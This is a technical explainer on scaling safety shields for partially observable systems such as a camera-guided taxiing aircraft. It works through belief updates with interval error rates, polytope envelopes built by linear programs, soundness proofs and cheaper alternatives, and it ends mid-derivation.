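# Scaling safety shields to large partially observable systems: the cost of polytope-based belief verification

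## Shields, hidden states and sets of beliefs

A shield is a runtime component that checks the actions a machine's controller chooses and lets through only those that pass a safety test. The test uses a model of how the machine moves. In its simplest form, it also needs the machine's exact position, which is unavailable for many machines. An aircraft or robot that estimates its position with a camera and a neural network will sometimes be wrong, and its designers know the error rates only roughly because they measured them on a finite set of test images. A shield for such a machine has to account for every position consistent with the readings so far.

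Scarbro and Mangal (2026) built a shield of this kind in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. It maintains a region of probability distributions that contains every estimate of the position consistent with the readings, and it recomputes the region at each step by solving many optimisation problems. The method worked on models with 16 and 50 states but was not practical on models with 82 and 344 states. By comparison, the best shields for visible states handle billions of states, according to the overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The extra computation comes from the hidden state, and the ways of reducing this computation differ in how much safety they give up.

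*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware designs too complex to verify. A shield is a small added component that corrects the design's output only when that output would break a critical property. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to controllers that learn by trial and error. There, the shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or corrects the action the learner picks.

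### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the cross-track error (the distance from the centre line in metres) and the heading error (the angle to the line in degrees). Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, modelled the system with 16 discrete states. One is a failure state, which the aircraft enters if it strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The other 15 combine five lateral positions (far left, left, centre, right, far right) with three headings (left, straight, right). At each step the controller steers the aircraft straight, left or right.

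A model of this type is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition probability T(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ under action a. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. In the taxiing model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, the moves are deterministic, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. For example, an aircraft at the far left that points straight ahead always leaves the taxiway if it turns left.

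If the controller could see the true state, a shield would need nothing more than a lookup table. Scarbro and Mangal call this table a perfect-perception shield and write it Ω(s), the set of actions allowed in state s. One way to build it starts from a set C of safe states in which the system can remain, and allows an action in s if the action keeps the system inside C with probability at least γ. In all four of their test models γ is 1. For the aircraft at the far left, the dynamics give these entries:

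| Heading at the far left | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| Straight | go straight, turn right |
| Left | turn right |
| Right | go straight, turn left |

Engineers compute such a table offline, before the machine moves, and this takes little computation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that the computation time is linear in the numbers of states, actions and steps when the table is for a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

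This is unreliable when the aircraft's position is estimated from camera images. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions, 398 of them from the far left. The network placed the aircraft at the centre in 152 of those 398, at the left in 145, and correctly at the far left in 101. A left turn is safe at the centre when the aircraft is pointing straight, so a shield that looked up the latest reading in the table would often allow a left turn that takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

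### From readings to a belief

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the state is hidden. After each move, the controller receives an observation o with probability Z(o|s), where s is the true state. In the taxiing case, Z("centre" | far left) is 152/398, or about 0.38. The model represents the camera, the weather and the network's millions of operations only through this table of rates.

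Since the controller cannot know the state, it can at best hold a belief b: a probability distribution over the states, given the actions and observations so far. (The states with probability above zero form the belief support, a coarser summary that some cheaper shields use.) Bayes' rule updates the belief after every action a and observation o:

1. Predict: y(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s). Each state passes its probability on to the states that the action leads to.
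2. Weight: u(s′) = Z(o|s′) y(s′). States that make the observation likely retain more of their probability.
3. Normalise: b′(s′) = u(s′) / Σⱼ u(j). Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1 again.

Suppose the aircraft points left, and the belief puts 0.2 on far left, 0.3 on left and 0.5 on centre. The controller turns right. In the model this straightens the heading and leaves the lateral position alone, so the prediction step carries the three numbers over to the three states with a straight heading. The network then outputs "centre". (The heading reading is equally likely in all three states, so it cancels.)

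| True position | Predicted belief | Rate of "centre" | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.2 | 0.382 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Left | 0.3 | 0.626 | 0.188 | 0.274 |
| Centre | 0.5 | 0.842 | 0.421 | 0.615 |

The reading has made the far left less likely without ruling it out. To decide whether the aircraft may now turn left, the shield adds up the belief on all states in which the table allows that action. This sum is the score

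φₐ(b) = Σ b(s), taken over the states s with a ∈ Ω(s).

Turning left is allowed in the left and centre positions, so its score is 0.274 + 0.615, or about 0.89. Going straight is allowed in all three positions and scores 1. The designer sets a safety threshold β, and an action passes if its score is at least β. The left turn passes at β = 0.85, but the shield blocks it at β = 0.9.

### Error rates known only as intervals

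The rate 0.382 is an estimate from 398 images, and another 398 would have given a somewhat different number. For states that rarely occur in the test data, the estimate can be far from the true rate. Scarbro and Mangal therefore replace each rate with an interval from Z⁻(o|s) to Z⁺(o|s). The resulting interval POMDP allows every table Z whose entries lie within their intervals and whose rates for each true state sum to 1.

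They compute the ends with Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method. At 95% confidence, the upper end is the rate at which a count at or below the observed one would have a 2.5% probability, and the lower end is the rate at which a count at or above the observed one would have that same probability. For the 152 "centre" readings out of 398, the interval runs from about 33% to 43%.

In 398 images, TaxiNet never placed a far-left aircraft at the far right. If the true rate of that error were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁹⁸. Setting this to 0.025 gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/398), or about 0.9%, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.9%. Allowing for a nonzero rate matters a great deal in a belief update, because a rate of zero sets a state's probability to zero, and the belief is then wrong if that was the true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues left such unseen transitions out when they computed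 confidence intervals for the safety of their system.

Simpler formulas give narrower intervals, but these can miss the true rate more often than their stated error rate, especially when the true rate is near 0 or 1. Scarbro and Mangal accept the wider Clopper-Pearson intervals because they need a guarantee that covers all the rates at once. They get it from the union bound, by which the probability that at least one interval misses its true rate is at most the sum of the separate miss probabilities. If those sum to α, then every true rate lies inside its interval with probability at least λ = 1 − α over the random draw of the test images.

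Each interval must therefore be wider to reach a given overall confidence. The five lateral positions and five lateral readings give 25 rates. For λ = 0.95, each interval may miss with probability 0.002, and the upper end for a count of zero in 398 rises from 0.9% to 1.7%. The full model with 16 states and 16 observations has 256 rates, so the allowed probability of a miss falls to about 0.0002 per interval. Allowing each of the 256 intervals a 5% chance of a miss would give no joint guarantee, since the sum would be 12.8, far above 1. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the error level by the number of possible readings. The union bound is also pessimistic because it is calculated without using the dependence between counts. All counts for one true state come from the same images, so a higher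 count for one reading means a lower count for the others.

### The exact rule

Each admissible table Z gives a different belief for the same history. In the taxiing example, the 95% intervals for the rate of "centre" are about 33% to 43% for far left, 61% to 64% for left, and 83% to 85% for centre. The belief in far left is highest, at about 0.126, when its own rate is at the top of its interval and the other two are at the bottom of theirs. It is lowest, at about 0.097, when these positions are reversed. The score for turning left therefore lies between roughly 0.87 and 0.90.

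Scarbro and Mangal's exact rule admits action a only if φₐ(b) ≥ β for every reachable belief b, meaning every belief that some admissible Z produces from the history. At β = 0.88, a shield that used only the estimated rates would admit the left turn, with its score of 0.89, but the exact rule blocks it. If the rule blocks every action, the run is stuck and the machine needs a fallback, such as braking.

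An admitted action can still be wrong, since a threshold of 0.9 allows up to a one-in-ten chance at each decision that the table forbids the action in the true state. Scarbro and Mangal prove that if the aircraft starts in the safe set C and takes only admitted actions, then, with probability at least λ over the test data, its chance of staying in C for H steps is at least (βγ)^H. With γ = 1 and the 20 steps of their taxiing runs, this lower bound is 0.36 for β = 0.95 and 0.12 for β = 0.9. The bound shrinks as runs get longer, so it is much more useful for short runs than for long ones.

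### Fixed and varying error rates

"Every admissible Z" can mean that one unknown table holds for the whole run (a fixed perception model), or that the true table may change from one step to the next as long as it stays within the intervals (a per-step-varying model).

The far-left images show how fixed and varying models differ. Suppose the network outputs "centre" at one step and "left" at the next. The rate of "centre" can be as high as 43%, and the rate of "left" can separately be as high as 41%. One table cannot contain both, because that would leave only 16% for the correct reading, "far left", whose interval starts at 21%. A varying model can use the 43% at the first step and the 41% at the second. It can therefore reach beliefs that no fixed model can, and a shield that guards against all of them blocks more actions.

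*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the distinction with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, while the effect of wind changes over time. When the state is visible and the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others, the two assumptions give the same optimal value for standard reward objectives. Bovy and colleagues prove that the values can differ under partial observability.

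Scarbro and Mangal define the reachable beliefs with a fixed table, but their shield allows for one that can change from step to step. This is safe because the beliefs reachable with a varying table include all those reachable with a fixed one. It also saves memory and time, because each update needs only the current set of beliefs. An exact treatment of a fixed table would have to go back over the whole history, since the table used at each step must match the one used at all earlier steps.

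The varying model has some appeal for a camera, since light changes while an aircraft taxis. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate TaxiNet counts for bright and dark conditions. Correct readings of the centred, straight state fell from 964 in bright conditions to 499 in dark ones, while confusions of that state with a neighbouring heading rose from 44 to 621. Shifts this large are a problem for both models, because intervals built from bright images alone would be unlikely to contain the dark rates, and then neither λ nor the safety guarantee would apply.

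### Polytopes, linear programs and the safe direction of error

There are infinitely many reachable beliefs, so a shield cannot check them one by one. Their exact set is also hard to store, because the division in Bayes' rule can give it an inconvenient shape and the number of corner cases can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal maintain a belief envelope, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable belief.

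Their envelope is a polytope. A belief over three positions consists of three numbers that sum to 1, so it is a point in a triangle. An inequality such as "the probability of far left is at most 0.13" cuts the triangle along a straight line and discards one side. The region left after a finite number of such cuts is a polytope, and with 16 states the same construction works in 15 dimensions. A template polytope fixes the directions of the cuts in advance, so only their positions have to be computed. Scarbro and Mangal use the simplest template, a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. In the taxiing example, with the bounds rounded outwards, the probability of far left is between 0.09 and 0.13, that of left between 0.26 and 0.29, and that of centre between 0.59 and 0.64.

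A linear program (LP) maximizes or minimizes a linear function under linear constraints, and reliable solvers have existed for decades. The score φₐ(b) is a sum of entries of b, and a polytope is defined by linear constraints, so one LP finds the lowest score over the polytope. For the left turn that value is 0.87, at the belief with 0.13 on far left, 0.28 on left and 0.59 on centre. Finding the polytope's bounds after each new reading takes many more LPs and most of the computing time.

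No admissible table produces exactly that worst belief, since the true maximum for far left is about 0.126. The envelope is an over-approximation, so it contains all the reachable beliefs and some unreachable ones. These extra beliefs can only lower the minimum score. At a threshold of 0.872, the shield would block the left turn, although the exact rule would admit it because its lowest score is 0.874. The shield is still sound, meaning that it never admits an action the exact rule would block.

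An under-approximation contains only some of the reachable beliefs, so it can cause the opposite error, in which the shield allows an action it should block. Suppose a shield tests a few sampled beliefs, and the highest probability of far left among them is 0.11. The lowest score it finds for the left turn is then 0.89. At β = 0.88 the shield allows the turn, although a reachable belief it did not sample scores 0.874.

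## How a polytope shield updates its bounds in one step

After each action and reading, the shield must update its belief envelope. Scarbro and Mangal use linear programs to recompute a fixed number of bounds instead of tracking the exact set of reachable beliefs.

### Why the shield does not store the exact set

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Linear constraints can only describe convex sets, and the set of reachable beliefs is not always convex.

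For example, suppose a robot is in one of three places, A, B or C, and has a sensor that outputs "on" or "off". In C the sensor outputs "on" exactly half the time. Nobody has tested it in A or B, so the rates of "on" there, p and q, could be anything from 0 to 1. At the start each place has probability 1/3, and the sensor outputs "on". The robot then makes a move that takes it from A to B or from B to A, but leaves it in place if it is in C. The sensor now outputs "off".

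Suppose p and q stay fixed throughout. A robot that is now in A was in B at the first reading, so A has weight q(1 − p). By the same reasoning, B has weight p(1 − q), and C has 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If p = 0 and q = 1, dividing by the total gives the belief (0.8, 0, 0.2). If p = 1 and q = 0, it gives (0, 0.8, 0.2). The point halfway between these beliefs is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). It requires A and B to have equal weights, so p = q, and each weight must be 0.5, twice the weight of C. But when p = q, each weight is p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25. No fixed pair of rates produces the halfway belief, so the set of possible beliefs is not convex.

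The gap closes if the rates can change between steps. If the rate of "on" in both A and B is 0.5 at the first reading and 0 at the second, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which give the halfway belief.

An observation update keeps a convex set of beliefs convex when each state has its own interval of rates and the rates may vary from step to step, which is the case Scarbro and Mangal's shield handles. If state s has predicted probability y, its weight after the reading can be any number from Z⁻(o|s)·y to Z⁺(o|s)·y. Both limits are linear in y, so the possible weights form a convex set. Dividing the weights by their total is a linear-fractional function, which keeps straight lines straight, and Convex Optimization for All's *02-03 Operations that preserve convexity* (2021) lists such functions among those that preserve convexity. Scarbro and Mangal write that a single update can make a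 convex set nonconvex, because it multiplies by uncertain rates and then divides by a total. This can happen when the rates in different states are linked, for example because poor light raises all of a camera's error rates together.

Even then, the shape would not be a serious problem for a shield. *Nonlinear Bayesian Estimation with Convex Sets of Probability Densities* (Noack, Klumpp and colleagues, 2008) covers Bayesian updates in which both the prior and the measurement model are known only to lie in convex sets. It proves that the exact updated set and its convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains it) give the same lowest and highest probability for every event, even after many updates. A shield's score φₐ(b) is the probability that the true state is one in which the table allows action a, so replacing the exact set with its hull would not change any decision.

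The number of corners is a much bigger obstacle. To find the hull, Noack and colleagues combine every corner of the belief set with every corner of the set of measurement models. If the two sets have m and n corners, the result usually has m·n corners, so the count grows exponentially with the number of readings. In their example, a radar altimeter flies over a mixture of trees and clear ground, and the probability of clear ground is between 0.3 and 0.8. Over four steps, the number of corners rose only from 2 to 5, because the readings were identical and many corners coincided. If none had coincided, the number would have doubled each time, from 2 to 16.

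Intervals make this growth much faster. For one reading in a model with 16 states, each state's rate can be at the top or bottom of its interval, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations. Starting from a single belief, the first reading produces up to 65,536 candidate corners and the second up to 4.3 billion. Many candidates lie inside the hull and could be dropped, but finding them takes further computation. Cozman (2013), in *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions*, found the same growth in networks of linked variables. There, the obvious exact method repeats the whole inference for every combination of corners, so it is practical only when few variables have uncertain distributions.

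### The constraints of one update

The shield avoids corners by storing bounds. Its envelope at time t is

B̂ₜ = { b : Aₜb ≤ dₜ, b ≥ 0, Σₛ b(s) = 1 }.

Each row of the matrix Aₜ is a direction in the space of beliefs, and the matching entry of dₜ is an offset that limits how far the envelope extends in that direction. The directions never change, so the number of inequalities doesn't grow as readings arrive. The polytope may have many corners, but the shield never has to list them.

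An update takes the old offsets, the action and the reading, and produces new offsets. The safety test then uses the new envelope.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A belief b in the old envelope, and the action | The predicted belief y |
| Weighting | y, and the reading's interval in each state | An unnormalised weight uₛ for each state |
| Normalisation | The weights u | A new belief b′ |
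| Template | Every b′ that the constraints above permit | One new offset for each direction |
| Safety test | The new envelope and a candidate action | The action's lowest score |

The prediction, weighting and normalisation stages are groups of constraints in one linear program, whose variables include the old belief and the rates. A solver searches over all the variables at once for the new belief that lies furthest in a given direction, instead of running the stages one after another on particular numbers.

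In a small example with two states, the old envelope bounds the probability of state 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. The action leaves the state unchanged, and the shield then receives a reading that has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The reading is evidence for state 1, and the shield must compute how strong that evidence is in the worst case.

**Prediction.** The constraint y = Tₐᵀb, where Tₐ is the matrix of transition probabilities for the action, is the prediction step of the ordinary Bayesian update in matrix form. The constraint is linear and the transition probabilities are known, so this stage needs no approximation. In the example, y = b, and y₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

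**Weighting.** The weight of state s is uₛ = yₛwₛ, where wₛ is the unknown rate of the reading and lies between Z⁻(o|s) and Z⁺(o|s). Both factors are variables, so their product is not linear, and a linear program cannot contain it. Scarbro and Mangal replace the product with four linear inequalities that McCormick published in 1976. Let y⁻ and y⁺ be known bounds on yₛ, and w⁻ and w⁺ the bounds on wₛ. Then (y − y⁻)(w − w⁻) cannot be negative, since neither factor is. Multiplying out the brackets and writing u for yw gives the first inequality below, and the other three come from the other pairings of upper and lower bounds:

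- u ≥ y⁻w + w⁻y − y⁻w⁻
- u ≥ y⁺w + w⁺y − y⁺w⁺
- u ≤ y⁺w + w⁻y − y⁺w⁻
- u ≤ y⁻w + w⁺y − y⁻w⁺

Every true product satisfies all four limits, so the replacement cannot exclude a reachable belief, but it does allow some false products. In the example, if y₁ = 0.5 and w₁ = 0.8, the true product is 0.40. Both lower limits are 0.39 and both upper limits are 0.41, so the program may use any weight in that range.

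This slack does not loosen the final bounds when each state has its own interval. A weight of 0.39 is incorrect for w₁ = 0.8, but it is the correct product for w₁ = 0.78, which is also an allowed rate. The rate appears nowhere else in the program, so the inequalities w⁻y ≤ u ≤ w⁺y would give the same bounds without the variable w. The four inequalities become useful when the rates are linked across states. Scarbro and Mangal point out that their method also works for any convex polytope of admissible rates, and in that setting an incorrect product can loosen the final bounds.

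**Normalisation.** The new belief is b′(s) = uₛ / Σⱼuⱼ, a ratio of variables. Charnes and Cooper published a way to remove such ratios in 1962. It introduces a new variable τ = 1/Σⱼuⱼ and multiplies every other variable by it, so that b̃ = τb, ỹ = τy, w̃ = τw and ũ = τu. Each old constraint remains true when both sides are multiplied by a positive number, and the program becomes:

- Σₛ ũₛ = 1
- Aₜb̃ ≤ τdₜ, with b̃ ≥ 0 and Σₛ b̃ₛ = τ
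- ỹ = Tₐᵀb̃
- τw⁻ ≤ w̃ ≤ τw⁺ for each state
- the four McCormick inequalities, with their constant terms multiplied by τ

All of these are linear, because the numbers that multiply τ are known in advance. The scaled weight ũₛ equals uₛ/Σⱼuⱼ, which is the new belief b′(s), so no division remains. The change of variables is exact, so the program has the same optimal value as the one with the ratio.

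The update needs a positive total, so at least one admissible table must give the reading some probability. Clopper-Pearson intervals guarantee this because their upper ends are above zero even for readings that never occurred in the test images.

Cozman used the same change of variables to bound probabilities in Bayesian networks. His program covers the joint distribution of all the uncertain variables, so s variables with m values each require mˢ unknowns. A shield that did this for its whole history would soon have a program too large to solve. Scarbro and Mangal summarise the past in an envelope at every step, which keeps the number of unknowns at roughly four or five times the number of states, however long the run lasts.

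Cozman also describes Lavine's method, which replaces the ratio with a yes-or-no test. The lowest value of a ratio N/D is above a number k exactly when the lowest value of N − kD is above zero. One test is enough to check a single threshold, but finding the bound itself takes a series of tests at different values of k.

### New bounds and the safety test

For each direction cᵢ in the template, the shield solves

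dₜ₊₁,ᵢ = max cᵢᵀb′

under the constraints above. With the two-state example it is possible to check the answers by hand. The ratio of the two new probabilities is (y₁w₁)/(y₂w₂), so state 1 does worst when its old probability and its rate are as low as possible and the rate in state 2 is as high as possible. Reversing all three gives the best case.

| | Old belief in state 1 | Rate in state 1 | Rate in state 2 | u₁ | u₂ | New belief in state 1 |
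|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 7/13 ≈ 0.538 |
| Highest | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 27/31 ≈ 0.871 |

The total weight in the lowest case is 0.52, so τ is about 1.92, and multiplying 0.28 by τ gives 0.538. The new envelope puts state 1 between 7/13 and 27/31 and state 2 between 4/31 and 6/13. Both bounds for state 1 have risen because the reading is more likely in that state. The interval has also widened, from 0.2 to about 0.33, because the update adds uncertainty about the rates to uncertainty about the old belief.

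The shield now tests each action available for the next move with one more linear program:

pₜ₊₁(a) = min φₐ(b), taken over all b in B̂ₜ₊₁.

Suppose the perfect-perception shield allows an action in state 1 and forbids it in state 2. The action's score is then the belief in state 1, and its lowest value is 7/13, or about 0.538. With a threshold of β = 0.6, the polytope shield blocks the action. A shield that kept a single belief and used the midpoint of every interval would get 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73, and allow it.

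If the machine can safely wait in both states, it could take another reading before trying again. If that reading is the same as the first, the update starts from the interval 7/13 to 27/31, and the lowest new belief in state 1 is 49/73, or about 0.67. The shield then admits the action, which it did not do after one reading, even though it used the least favourable rates in both updates.

### Coordinate bounds and richer templates

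The experiments use only a lower and an upper bound on each state's probability, a template that Scarbro and Mangal call a hypercube. Updating these bounds requires solving two linear programs per state at every step.

In the two-state example, these bounds describe the reachable beliefs exactly, because a set of beliefs over two states is an interval. With more states, they lose information about how the probabilities vary together. Suppose the reachable beliefs over four states form the straight line from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) to (0.3, 0.5, 0, 0.2). An action allowed only in states 1 and 2 scores 0.8 along this line. The coordinate bounds are 0.3 to 0.5 for states 1 and 2, and 0 to 0.2 for states 3 and 4. These bounds also permit the belief (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), where the action scores only 0.6. At β = 0.75, the shield would block the action even though it meets the threshold at every reachable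 belief.

Adding the combined probability of states 3 and 4 to the template as another direction would fix this. The linear program for that direction would return 0.2, and the lowest score would be 0.8 again. A designer could add one such direction for every action, which would require solving one more linear program per action at each step. The template would then add no imprecision to the safety test in the current update.

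An unreachable belief in the current envelope is a possible starting point for the next one, so excess from earlier updates can carry over. Limiting this excess requires directions that capture how the probabilities of different states vary together, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of states. Scarbro and Mangal mention other shapes, including ellipsoids and polytopes stored by their corners, but with these too, a tighter fit takes more computation.

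### What an admitted action guarantees

Scarbro and Mangal prove two theorems. One concerns a single decision. If the true observation rates lie within their intervals, then for every action a that the shield admits after a history hₜ,

Pr[a ∈ Ω(sₜ) | hₜ] ≥ β.

The perfect-perception shield would allow the action in the true state with probability at least β. This bound holds for every table of rates within the intervals, including the true one.

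The proof first shows that the envelope always contains every reachable belief:

1. At the start, the envelope contains the initial belief by construction.
2. Suppose it contains every reachable belief at time t. Each reachable belief b′ at time t + 1 comes from one of these beliefs, b, through an update with some admissible rates w.
3. The values of b, w and b′, with the predictions and weights between them, satisfy all the constraints in the linear programs. Each program's maximum is therefore at least as large as the value that b′ gives in that direction.
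4. It follows that b′ satisfies every inequality of the new envelope. The same argument then applies at the next step, and so on.

Under the true rates, the probability that the table allows action a is φₐ(b) for one of the reachable beliefs b. The envelope contains b, so φₐ(b) is at least the minimum of φₐ over the envelope. The shield admits a only if that minimum is at least β.

The argument relies on correct transition probabilities, a correct initial belief and exact solutions. A solver that stops slightly short of a maximum could exclude a reachable belief, so an implementation should round its bounds outwards.

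The theorem says nothing about blocked actions, and the shield cannot tell whether the exact rule would have blocked them too.

### Safety over a whole run

The second theorem is the bound on staying in the safe set C for H steps. For a system that starts in C and takes only admitted actions, the full statement is

Pr[ Pr(the system stays in C for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ ] ≥ λ.

The outer probability is over the random draw of the test data, and the inner one is over the run.

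Scarbro and Mangal prove the inner part one step at a time. Suppose the system has stayed in C so far. The probability that the table allows the next action is at least β, and an allowed action keeps the system in C with probability at least γ. The probability of staying in C for one more step is therefore at least βγ, and the probability of staying in C for all H steps is at least (βγ)ᴴ.

This proof has a gap. The single-decision theorem gives a probability of β over all runs that fit the history, but the multiplication requires that probability over only those runs that have never left C. The two probabilities can differ if a system can leave C and come back.

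Take β = 0.9 and γ = 1, and suppose the readings carry no information. At the first step, the table allows the action in 90% of runs and forbids it in the other 10%, which leave C. At the second step, the next action would bring the runs outside C back, so the table allows it there. Suppose the table forbids it in some of the runs still in C, and that these make up 10% of the original total. The action again scores 0.9, so the shield admits it. After this step, only 80% of runs have stayed in C throughout, which is below the 81% that the theorem guarantees.

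The proof is valid if leaving C is irreversible or if the readings always reveal that the system has left. The first condition is natural when leaving means a crash, and in the taxiing model the failure state is absorbing (no action leads out of it). If neither condition holds and γ = 1, a weaker bound still applies. Each step adds at most 1 − β to the probability that some action was forbidden, so the chance of staying in C over H steps is at least 1 − H(1 − β). For β = 0.95, this bound reaches zero after 20 steps.

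Even the stronger bound falls quickly. With γ = 1, as in all four test models, it is βᴴ:

| β | 10 steps | 20 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.0003 | below 0.000001 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 | 0.122 | 0.072 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.358 | 0.277 | 0.077 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.605 | 0.366 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.975 | 0.951 | 0.905 |

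At β = 0.9 the bound halves about every 7 steps, and at β = 0.95 about every 14. To guarantee a 90% chance of safety, a designer would need β to be about 0.995 for 20 steps and about 0.999 for 100. The highest threshold in the experiments was 0.95. A higher threshold would give a more useful guarantee, but the shield would block more actions. The bound falls faster when γ is below 1. With β = 0.95, lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 reduces the bound for 20 steps from 0.36 to 0.29.

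The bound is low partly because the proof assumes the worst case at every step. It assumes that each admitted action barely passes the test, although many score well above β. It also counts every forbidden action as an immediate exit from C, although some would have done no harm. The experimental runs avoided failure much more often than the bound guarantees.

The theorem also assumes that the shield always admits at least one action. It does not cover runs in which the shield admits none, so the safety of the fallback needs a separate argument.

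Both theorems apply to the finite model, which for many machines is a simplification of continuous motion. The 82-state model of a cart balancing a pole divides the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity into three ranges each, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations plus a failure state. A single state therefore covers a third of the modelled range of pole angles, and an action that is safe at one end of that third may be unsafe at the other. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that a designer could account for this error by lowering γ or shrinking the safe set, but leave the details to future work.

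## Getting the same guarantee with less computation

Scarbro and Mangal report that one call to the polytope shield takes 83.1 milliseconds on average in the taxiing model, while a shield that tracks a single belief takes 9.4 microseconds. Some extra work is unavoidable because the polytope shield guards against a whole set of beliefs. But much of it comes from using general-purpose linear programs, which simple algebra can replace with sums, sorting and sign checks that are just as sound. Scarbro and Mangal timed only the version with linear programs, so the derivations below come with operation counts and small numerical checks instead of running times.

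### Removing the rates from the linear programs

In the update program, each unknown rate wₛ appears only in its own interval and in its own product, uₛ = yₛwₛ. As noted earlier, the shield can therefore replace the four McCormick inequalities for each state with

w⁻ₛyₛ ≤ uₛ ≤ w⁺ₛyₛ.

The earlier two-state example confirms this. With y₁ = 0.5 and a rate between 0.7 and 0.9, McCormick's upper limits at w₁ = 0.9 are 0.45 and 0.47, and the lower limits at w₁ = 0.7 are 0.35 and 0.33. The weight can therefore be anything from 0.35 to 0.45, the same range as multiplying 0.5 by every rate from 0.7 to 0.9.

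The shorter inequalities save time because they don't need the lowest and highest predicted probability of each state, which McCormick's inequalities use as coefficients. Scarbro and Mangal solve two linear programs per state to find these probabilities, then two more to find the new bounds. Removing the first two reduces the number of programs per step from 1,376 to 688 for a system with 344 states. The remaining programs are also smaller, and they return the same bounds as before, so the shield allows the same actions.

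The rates for one state must still sum to 1 over all readings. Since only one reading arrives at each step, the shield can account for this by trimming the interval in advance. In Scarbro and Mangal's version of the two-state example, the raw interval for the received reading in state 1 is 0.65 to 0.95. The only other reading has a rate between 0.10 and 0.30, so the received reading's rate must be between 0.70 and 0.90. The shortcut still works after trimming, because it fails only if the rates of different states are linked, and trimming doesn't link them.

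### Coordinate bounds without a solver

Suppose the envelope consists of a lower bound ℓₛ and an upper bound hₛ on the probability of each state. An action's score is lowest when the states that allow it have as little probability as possible. Their total cannot fall below the sum of their lower bounds, and the other states cannot hold more than the sum of their upper bounds. The lowest score is therefore

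max( Σ ℓₛ over the states that allow a, 1 − Σ hₛ over the states that forbid a ).

In the taxiing example, the bounds were 0.09 to 0.13 for far left, 0.26 to 0.29 for left and 0.59 to 0.64 for centre. A left turn is forbidden only at the far left, so the two numbers are 0.26 + 0.59 = 0.85 and 1 − 0.13 = 0.87. The larger, 0.87, is also the linear program's answer.

Computing the new bounds after a reading is harder, because each new probability is a ratio. As in Lavine's method, the shield can avoid the division by guessing a value μ for the lower bound on state i and testing the guess:

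1. Give state i the coefficient 1 − μ and every other state the coefficient −μ.
2. Multiply each coefficient by the least favourable rate, which is w⁻ for state i and w⁺ for the others.
3. For each old state, average these products over the states to which the action leads. Call the result f(s).
4. Find the lowest value of Σ f(s)b(s) within the old bounds. If it is at least zero, μ is a valid lower bound, and the shield tries a larger value. Otherwise it tries a smaller one.

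The fourth step needs only a sort. The shield gives every state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the states that have the smallest f(s). For the left turn in the taxiing example, the lower bounds add up to 0.94, which leaves 0.06. The far left position gets 0.04, which brings it to its upper bound of 0.13. The left position gets the other 0.02. The result is (0.13, 0.28, 0.59), the same worst belief that the linear program found.

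In the two-state example, the old belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. At μ = 0.5, the test gives 0.4 × 0.35 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.02, so 0.5 is a valid lower bound. At μ = 0.6, the result is −0.032, so 0.6 is too high. The result is zero at μ = 7/13, which matches the earlier bound. Peter Walley's generalised Bayes rule, a standard rule for updating sets of probabilities, defines conditional bounds this way.

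Thirty halvings locate a bound to within about one billionth. For 344 states, this requires about 20,600 sorts of 344 numbers at each step. The sums over transitions split into parts that do not depend on μ, so the shield needs to compute them only once per step. It can also stop the search early without losing soundness if it keeps the last value that passed the test. The method requires separate bounds for each state, so a template with other directions would again need a linear program in the fourth step.

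### Testing an action backwards through the history

A shield only needs a yes or no for each action, and it can get this without computing an envelope at all. Let χₐ(s) be 1 if the perfect-perception shield allows action a in state s, and 0 if it does not. The score of a is a ratio, with the weight of the allowed states above the line and the total weight below. It is at least β exactly when

Σₛ (χₐ(s) − β) × (weight of s) ≥ 0.

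The least favourable rates are easy to find if the shield works backwards from the present:

1. Start with the values Vₜ(s) = χₐ(s) − β. An allowed state has the value 1 − β and a forbidden one has −β.
2. Multiply each value by the least favourable rate of the latest reading. This is the lower end of the interval if the value is positive and the upper end if it is negative.
3. For each state at the previous step, average the results over the transitions of the action taken there.
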